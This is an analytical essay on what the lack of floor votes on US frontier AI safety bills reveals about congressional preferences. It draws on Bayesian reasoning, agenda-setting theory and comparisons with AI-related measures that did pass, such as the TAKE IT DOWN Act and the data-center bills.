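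Senators who wanted frontier AI rules could have tried the same procedure in July 2025. An amendment requiring government testing would probably have broken the Byrd Rule, but its sponsor could have asked the Senate to waive the rule. A waiver needs 60 votes, and the vote puts every senator on record whether or not it passes. John Kennedy sought one that morning for a teachers' tax break and lost, although 54 senators voted with him. The floor log for the hours after midnight lists no similar attempt on AI safety. Hawley and Blumenthal did not introduce S. 2938 until September.

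## What does the lack of a vote show about what members of Congress want?

Most members of Congress have never had the chance to vote on a frontier AI bill, so the lack of a vote doesn't show whether they would support one. Working out what people want from what they choose, known as revealed preference, requires that they had a choice. A shopper who buys apples when oranges cost the same probably prefers apples, but if the shop had no oranges, the purchase shows nothing about the shopper's taste for them.

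Recorded votes can mislead too. Ted Cruz voted to strike his own moratorium on state AI laws once he knew he would lose. But a recorded vote still shows how each member chose between two outcomes. When a bill never gets a vote, that mostly reflects a decision by whoever controls the schedule. Scholars who estimate members' views from roll calls have the same problem on a larger scale, because leaders choose what members vote on.

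Members can support a bill that never reaches the floor by cosponsoring it, signing a letter, voting for it in committee or using up favors with their leaders to get it scheduled. These choices help show what members want only if the reader knows what members give up to make them and how often bills get votes at all.

### How often bills get a vote

In recent Congresses, about one bill in ten has come out of committee, and fewer have passed even one chamber. Members of the 118th Congress introduced roughly 16,000 bills, and 274 of them, about 1.7 percent, became law. These shares understate how many proposals advance, because Congress often puts the text of one bill into another.

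No complete official count of AI bills exists, but a tracker by the law firm Steptoe gives a partial one for the first year of the 119th Congress. Its sections on consumer protection, developers and the workplace list 36 bills. By January 2026, one had become law and two more had passed the House, so about 8 percent had passed at least one chamber. That is close to the rate for bills in general, but Steptoe chose which bills to list, so the true rate for AI bills could easily be lower.

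None of the 16 bills that the firm lists under restrictions on developers had passed either chamber, compared with three of the other 20. If the developer bills had the same chance of passing as the others, all 16 would still have failed about 7 percent of the time, so this is only weak evidence that Congress treats them differently. The group is also mixed, with bills on sports betting and trade with China alongside the AI LEAD Act.

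The tracker also misses provisions that advance as part of other bills. It listed the FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese technology, as merely introduced, although Congress had put similar limits into the defense bill it passed in December 2025.

### What one missing vote is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an observer should learn from a missing vote. The observer starts with some odds that a majority opposes the bill. To update them, the observer divides the chance of no vote if a majority opposes the bill by the chance of no vote if a majority supports it, then multiplies the starting odds by the result.

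Suppose that 10 percent of bills with majority support get a vote, and 2 percent of bills without it do. Then 90 percent of the first group and 98 percent of the second get no vote, so a bill without majority support is about 1.09 times as likely to go without a vote (0.98/0.90). An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that a bill lacked majority support would raise that estimate to about 52 percent after learning that it never got a vote.

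A missing vote is more informative when a bill had a good chance of getting one. If a committee has approved the bill and its sponsors are publicly demanding a vote, the chance of a vote might be 50 percent if members support the bill and 5 percent if they don't. The lack of a vote would then be 1.9 times as likely (0.95/0.50) if members don't support the bill. An observer who initially saw a 50 percent chance that they don't would raise that estimate to 66 percent.

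All four percentages are invented. Nobody can directly measure the vote rate for bills with majority support, because without a vote nobody knows which bills have it. The 11 AI bills that House committees approved in the summer of 2026 allow a rough check. Most of them were about research, data and teaching, and probably had majority support, yet none had reached the floor by September 17. If each had a 24 percent chance of a vote, the chance that none would get one was only about 5 percent. So 24 percent is a reasonable upper limit, and using it lowers the ratio for a bill approved in committee from 1.9 to 1.25.

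| Case | Chance of a vote with majority support | Chance of a vote without it | Ratio | An even chance of opposition becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill (invented figures) | 10% | 2% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Approved in committee, sponsors demanding a vote (invented figures) | 50% | 5% | 1.9 | 66% |
| Approved in committee, with the upper limit from the 11 House bills | 24% | 5% | 1.25 | 56% |

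The 11 bills in this check are not independent trials, because ten came out of a single markup and the same few leaders decided the fate of all of them. The true chance could be well above 24 percent in a year when leaders were more receptive or had more time. The check also covers only about twelve weeks, with the August recess in the middle.

The same dependence matters for the frontier bills as a group. If one chair or one Speaker stopped most of the ten bills for the same reason, the missing votes are closer to one piece of evidence than ten, and the ratio stays near 1. Multiplying 1.09 by itself ten times gives about 2.4, a sizable shift, but that calculation is valid only if each missing vote is independent evidence.

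A scheduled vote is much more informative about what members want than the lack of one. In the figures for an ordinary bill, leaders schedule 10 percent of bills with majority support and 2 percent of those without it, so learning that a vote is scheduled multiplies the odds of majority support by five, even before the votes are counted.

### The case that members don't want the rules

The simplest explanation for why frontier AI bills get no vote is that most members don't want them. The best argument for this is that a majority that wanted a vote could get one. House members elect the Speaker, adopt the chamber's rules and can bypass both with a discharge petition. Some political scientists conclude that leaders can block only what a majority lets them block.

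Members have used discharge petitions more than once in this Congress. A year after the first petition on the Epstein files, a petition for a follow-up bill also reached 218 signatures, according to ABC News' *Discharge petition on 2nd Epstein files bill secures 218 signatures* (2026). There is no sign of a similar petition for an AI bill. No senator forced a vote on AI safety during the long amendment session of July 2025.

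This is good evidence that no House majority wanted an AI bill enough to defy the Speaker, but much weaker evidence that no majority would have voted for one. Members who sign a petition against their own leaders can lose a committee post or fundraising help, while voting yes on a bill that the leaders have scheduled does not carry that risk. The recesses around the election also left little time for a petition.

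A majority can also want a law without agreeing on any of the bills. Suppose 35 senators want licensing and insist on keeping state laws, 30 want audits and insist on overriding state laws, and 35 want no federal rules. Then 65 senators want federal rules, but neither bill gets near 60 votes. The split between Cruz and Maria Cantwell over state laws looks much like this. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

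### The case that leaders block what a majority would accept

Political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins have the best-known theory of how leaders can stop a popular bill. Their book *Setting the Agenda* argues that the majority party in the House has acted as a cartel since 1890, when the chamber adopted rules that curbed obstruction by the minority. The party uses its control of committees and the schedule to keep bills it dislikes from reaching the floor.

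Whether a bill gets a House vote depends mainly on support within the majority party, not the whole House. Republicans won 220 seats in 2024 and Democrats won 215. If all 215 Democrats and 40 Republicans favored an AI bill, it would pass easily, 255 to 180, but most Republicans would oppose it. A Speaker who allowed that vote would anger most of the members who elected him. Scholars call it a "roll" when a bill passes despite opposition from most of the majority party.

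On this theory, leaders act on behalf of their party's members, so the missing vote is evidence of what most Republican members want, or at least of what they don't want to vote on. This differs from the popular account, in which a few powerful people block what everyone else wants.

Cox and McCubbins support the theory partly by showing that the majority party is almost never rolled, but *Parties, agendas, and roll rates*, an article in the Journal of Theoretical Politics, calculates that chance alone would produce about the same roll rates. It adds that a majority party may sometimes deliberately cause its own roll, so a roll doesn't necessarily mean that its leaders lost control.

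The Kids Online Safety Act is probably the best recent example of a bill that one chamber wanted and the other chamber's leaders stopped. The bill, written by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, would have required online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from harms such as sexual exploitation and the promotion of eating disorders. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 on July 30, 2024, together with a children's privacy bill. A House committee approved a version that September, but House Republican leaders had concerns about free speech and never held a floor vote, so the bill died when that Congress ended.

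The Senate vote, with 91 in favor, shows that a bill can have wide support in one chamber and still never get a vote in the other. It doesn't show what the House wanted. It may also overstate support in the Senate, because some senators may have voted yes on a popular bill while expecting the House to stop it.

The cartel theory fits the FRONTIER Act and the Lieu–Moran shutdown bill reasonably well, since both would put duties on companies that the president and Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to leave alone. It fits H.R. 9363, the voluntary testing bill, badly. Every Republican who voted on that bill in committee supported it, so a cartel that protects its members from bills they dislike had no obvious reason to stop it. A crowded schedule is a better explanation for that bill. The theory is also about the House, and applies less well to the Senate because the majority leader there has far weaker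 tools.

### The case that sponsors want the position more than the law

A member can benefit from a bill that never passes. *Congress*, a 1974 book by the political scientist David Mayhew, starts from the premise that members constantly do things to get reelected. It sorts these into advertising, which spreads the member's name; credit claiming, which persuades people that the member made the government do something; and position taking, which means publicly stating a judgment that voters or interest groups will like.

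In Mayhew's terms, sponsoring a stalled AI bill is position taking, though it is usually described as seeking credit. Position taking needs no result because, as Mayhew wrote, "the position itself is the political commodity." To claim credit, a member has to persuade people that he or she caused a result, which is hard on any large matter in a Congress of 535 members.

Several events in this history look like position taking. Romney's group introduced its licensing bill two weeks before the 118th Congress ended. Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act a month before the end of the 119th, with no Republican sponsor. John Kennedy and Mark Warner each asked for unanimous consent in September 2026 and failed to get it. Even a failed request lets a senator give a speech, get a headline and blame an opponent. Members can also show concern with little effort by founding a caucus. Solender reported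 that Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam founded one that month for small AI businesses, with a federal framework among its goals.

The election calendar counts against the cynical reading that senators backed these bills to please voters. Romney was retiring. Hawley and Schiff both won six-year terms in 2024, so neither faces voters until 2030. Of the senators who pushed hardest, only Warner's seat was on the ballot in November 2026. Senators also care about their reputations in Washington, and some want to be president, but motives that broad could explain nearly anything they do.

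Among the sponsors, Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, and Lori Trahan accepted a public fight with groups that had been her allies. A member who only wanted to take a position could have done so much more easily by writing a stricter bill alone.

Mayhew's argument also applies to opponents. He thought that members could believably claim credit for blocking bills in subcommittee, because the audience for such work is small and attentive. An AI company or a White House aide will know who stopped a bill, even if voters never find out.

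Members who have no strong view of a bill also benefit when it never gets a vote. Mayhew described congressional offices that keep two form letters on a controversial issue, one for supporters and one for opponents, worded so that they don't directly contradict each other. A roll call makes that harder because it puts the member on record for one side. A Republican whose constituents include worried parents and whose donors include a large AI company might sincerely prefer that the Senate never vote on S. 2938, whatever the member thinks of the bill.

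### The case that keeping the question off the floor is power

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz thought that researchers who studied only decisions would miss much of how power works. Their 1963 paper, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, defined "nondecision-making" as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. On this view, a Congress that votes 417 to 3 on electricity costs and never on model safety does so because someone has kept the dangerous question away from members, not simply because time ran out.

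Bachrach and Baratz say that one party exercises power over another only when the two want different things and the second gives way for fear of losing something it values more. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power over him, although an onlooker would see the same thing if the man had stopped out of fear.

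The AI bills raise the same ambiguity. A Republican who stays quiet about S. 2938 may agree with Trump that the danger is a hoax, or may fear a hostile post from Trump and a well-funded primary opponent. The silence would be a result of power only in the second case, but the public record looks the same in both.

Their "rule of anticipated reactions", a phrase they took from the political theorist Carl Friedrich, is more useful for reading the bills themselves. If a president sends Congress only bills that members will like, a perfect record of passage doesn't show that he has power over them. Conversely, if sponsors remove whatever a chair or president would reject before they introduce a bill, that person has influenced the bill without acting on it. Hawley and Blumenthal included licensing in their 2023 framework but dropped it from their 2025 bill, and H.R. 9363 keeps testing voluntary.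 The stalled bills are therefore probably weaker than what some of their sponsors want, so even a vote on them would not have measured how much restraint those members favor.

Explanations based on things that didn't happen are hard to test. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a reply in the same journal, argued that the idea of a nondecision confuses covert control with a more general bias in institutions and doesn't help empirical research. Both criticisms apply here. The term covers both a Senate rule that lets one member block a request, which is a general bias against new laws of every kind, and Cruz's refusal to hold a markup, which is one person's choice.

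The AI case also differs from the hidden suppression that Bachrach and Baratz had in mind, because the leaders kept the issue from a roll call but not from public debate. In September 2026 frontier AI was front-page news, the president posted about it, and Rand Paul and Cruz objected on the Senate floor under their own names.

### The AI measures that did get votes

Comparing the frontier bills with measures that reached the floor is a better test than theory alone because it shows what leaders were willing to schedule.

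| Measure | Result | Main duty falls on | Position of the leaders who mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Senate by unanimous consent, House 409 to 2, law in May 2025 | People who publish intimate images without consent, and platforms | Cruz sponsored it and Trump signed it |
| Priority for American chip buyers (GAIN AI Act) | Passed the Senate in October 2025 inside the defense bill, dropped from the final text | Chipmakers | White House opposed it |
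| Remote access to chips | House 369 to 22, January 2026 | Exporters and cloud companies | House leaders scheduled it |
| Data center power costs | House 417 to 3, September 2026 | State utility regulators | Johnson praised it |
| Permitting and data centers | House 249 to 176, December 2026, after Senate passage | Federal agencies and data centers | A top priority for Republican leaders |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Senate 91 to 3, July 2024, no House vote | Online platforms | House leaders had objections |

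The TAKE IT DOWN Act shows that Congress is willing to impose a binding duty on technology companies. It makes publishing intimate images without consent a crime, including AI-generated images, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a victim asks. It had advantages that no frontier bill has. Victims, many of them teenagers, could testify, hardly anyone defends the conduct, and the First Lady campaigned for the bill. Its lead sponsor in the Senate was Cruz, who has done more than anyone to stop the frontier bills.

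The power-cost bill requires much less. State regulators would have to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the new power and transmission they need, but they could reject it. ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026) reported that supporters called the bill a "modest first start". Members passed it on what they expected to be their last day in Washington before the election. A near-unanimous vote on a bill that requires so little mostly shows that members wanted to be seen acting on electricity prices.

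The permitting bill is the most useful comparison because it was large, technical and disputed. It would shorten environmental reviews, generally require legal challenges to a project within 150 days and make data centers pay for their energy. Hakeem Jeffries, Frank Pallone, several major environmental groups and the NAACP opposed it, while industry groups and the AFL-CIO supported it, according to MPR News' *House passes bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Its 249 votes were about 59 percent of those cast, short of the two thirds needed to pass under suspension of the rules. Leaders therefore had to use a procedure that takes more time and effort, and they did so in the same crowded weeks when they had no time for H.R. 9363.

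In the weeks before the election, the four senators who lead the energy and environment committees finished a permitting deal, while another group of senators' talks on AI safety stalled. The Senate passed the permitting bill in November, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Republican leaders had made it a top goal because Democrats would take over in January, and the White House celebrated the result in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026). But lawmakers had worked on permitting for years, and the Senate talks on frontier AI were a few months old.

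Chip export controls fall in between. In January 2026 the House voted to extend the controls to customers who use restricted chips through cloud computing. The GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers put American buyers ahead of those in China and other countries of concern, passed the Senate as part of the defense bill in 2025, but negotiators removed it after the White House and Nvidia objected. So members of both parties will vote to restrain a company as powerful as Nvidia when the reason is competition with China, which counts against the idea that they simply defer to the industry.

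The support of the relevant leaders separates the measures that got votes from the frontier bills much better than disagreement, binding duties or technical difficulty, each of which was also present in at least one of the successful measures. Every measure in the table that cleared a chamber had the backing, or at least the consent, of that chamber's leaders, and the two that then stopped did so when House leaders or the White House objected. This fits the account of leaders blocking bills, though six cases aren't enough to tell whether they do so on their own behalf or their members'.

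The leaders' attitude may also reflect what the bills would require of companies. None of the measures that passed would require a company to do anything before it trains or releases a model. The four other bills in Steptoe's tracker that had passed the House by January 2026 gave instructions to federal agencies, for example to assess terrorists' use of generative AI or to teach small businesses about it. The frontier bills would impose costs now to prevent harms that the president says are imaginary, and the people who benefited most would never know that the bills had protected them.

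### Cosponsors, committee votes and polls

Cosponsor counts are the easiest evidence to collect, and they suggest that few members care much about these bills. More than 60 senators cosponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, while Hawley introduced S. 2938 with one cosponsor, the AI LEAD Act has five sponsors, and the FRONTIER Act has six. Signing on takes one phone call from a staff member, so these numbers are low even for bills that leaders dislike.

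Cosponsor counts understate support, sometimes by a lot. H.R. 9363 had seven cosponsors in mid-November, after 29 members had voted for it in committee. Many members vote for bills they never cosponsored. Counts also depend on how hard sponsors recruit, and a sponsor who wants a balance between the parties may turn away extra cosponsors from one of them.

The pattern across bills fits Mayhew's position-taking account better than any single count does. Senators and representatives have written at least half a dozen frontier AI bills since 2023, most with only a few sponsors. Members who mainly wanted a law would have an incentive to combine their bills, as the four permitting negotiators did, while members who wanted to take a position would each want their own bill. Real disagreement over licensing, audits and state laws would also lead to some separate bills, so the pattern supports the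 position-taking account only moderately.

Committee votes are better evidence of what members want than the lack of a floor vote, because committee members had to choose. The votes for H.R. 9363 and its 2024 predecessor show that voluntary testing has broad support among the members who know the subject best. This suggests that, for voluntary testing, the obstacle is leaders and the schedule. The votes provide almost no evidence about support for mandatory testing, since a member may support a voluntary program because it is voluntary.

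More than 100 House Democrats signed a letter in September 2026 asking Speaker Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced meaningful AI safeguards, ABC News reported. That is nearly half of the Democratic caucus and less than a quarter of the House. The signers named a goal rather than a bill, and Johnson was certain to refuse their request, so the letter could reflect either sincere support or position taking. Still, it makes it difficult to argue that almost no one in Congress wants restraint.

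Anonymous surveys of members of Congress and their staff could in principle settle part of the question, because respondents would have nothing to gain from posturing. No published survey seems to have asked them about these bills. Questions about AI regulation in general would not help much, because nearly everyone can favor "guardrails" while disagreeing about which ones to adopt.

Many polls measure voters' views, but they don't show what members of Congress want. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, nearly two thirds of respondents were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, and 57 percent about their effect on water supplies. A similar share of Americans told the Annenberg survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI, yet the House has passed a bill on power costs and has not voted on model safety.

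The size of support therefore can't explain the difference, but its intensity might. People see their electricity bill every month, and anger over data centers helped Democratic candidates in the 2026 elections. Members know that a voter who thinks the government should do more about AI may still choose a candidate for other reasons. If intensity is the explanation, many members could favor frontier AI rules and still reasonably rank them below many other issues.
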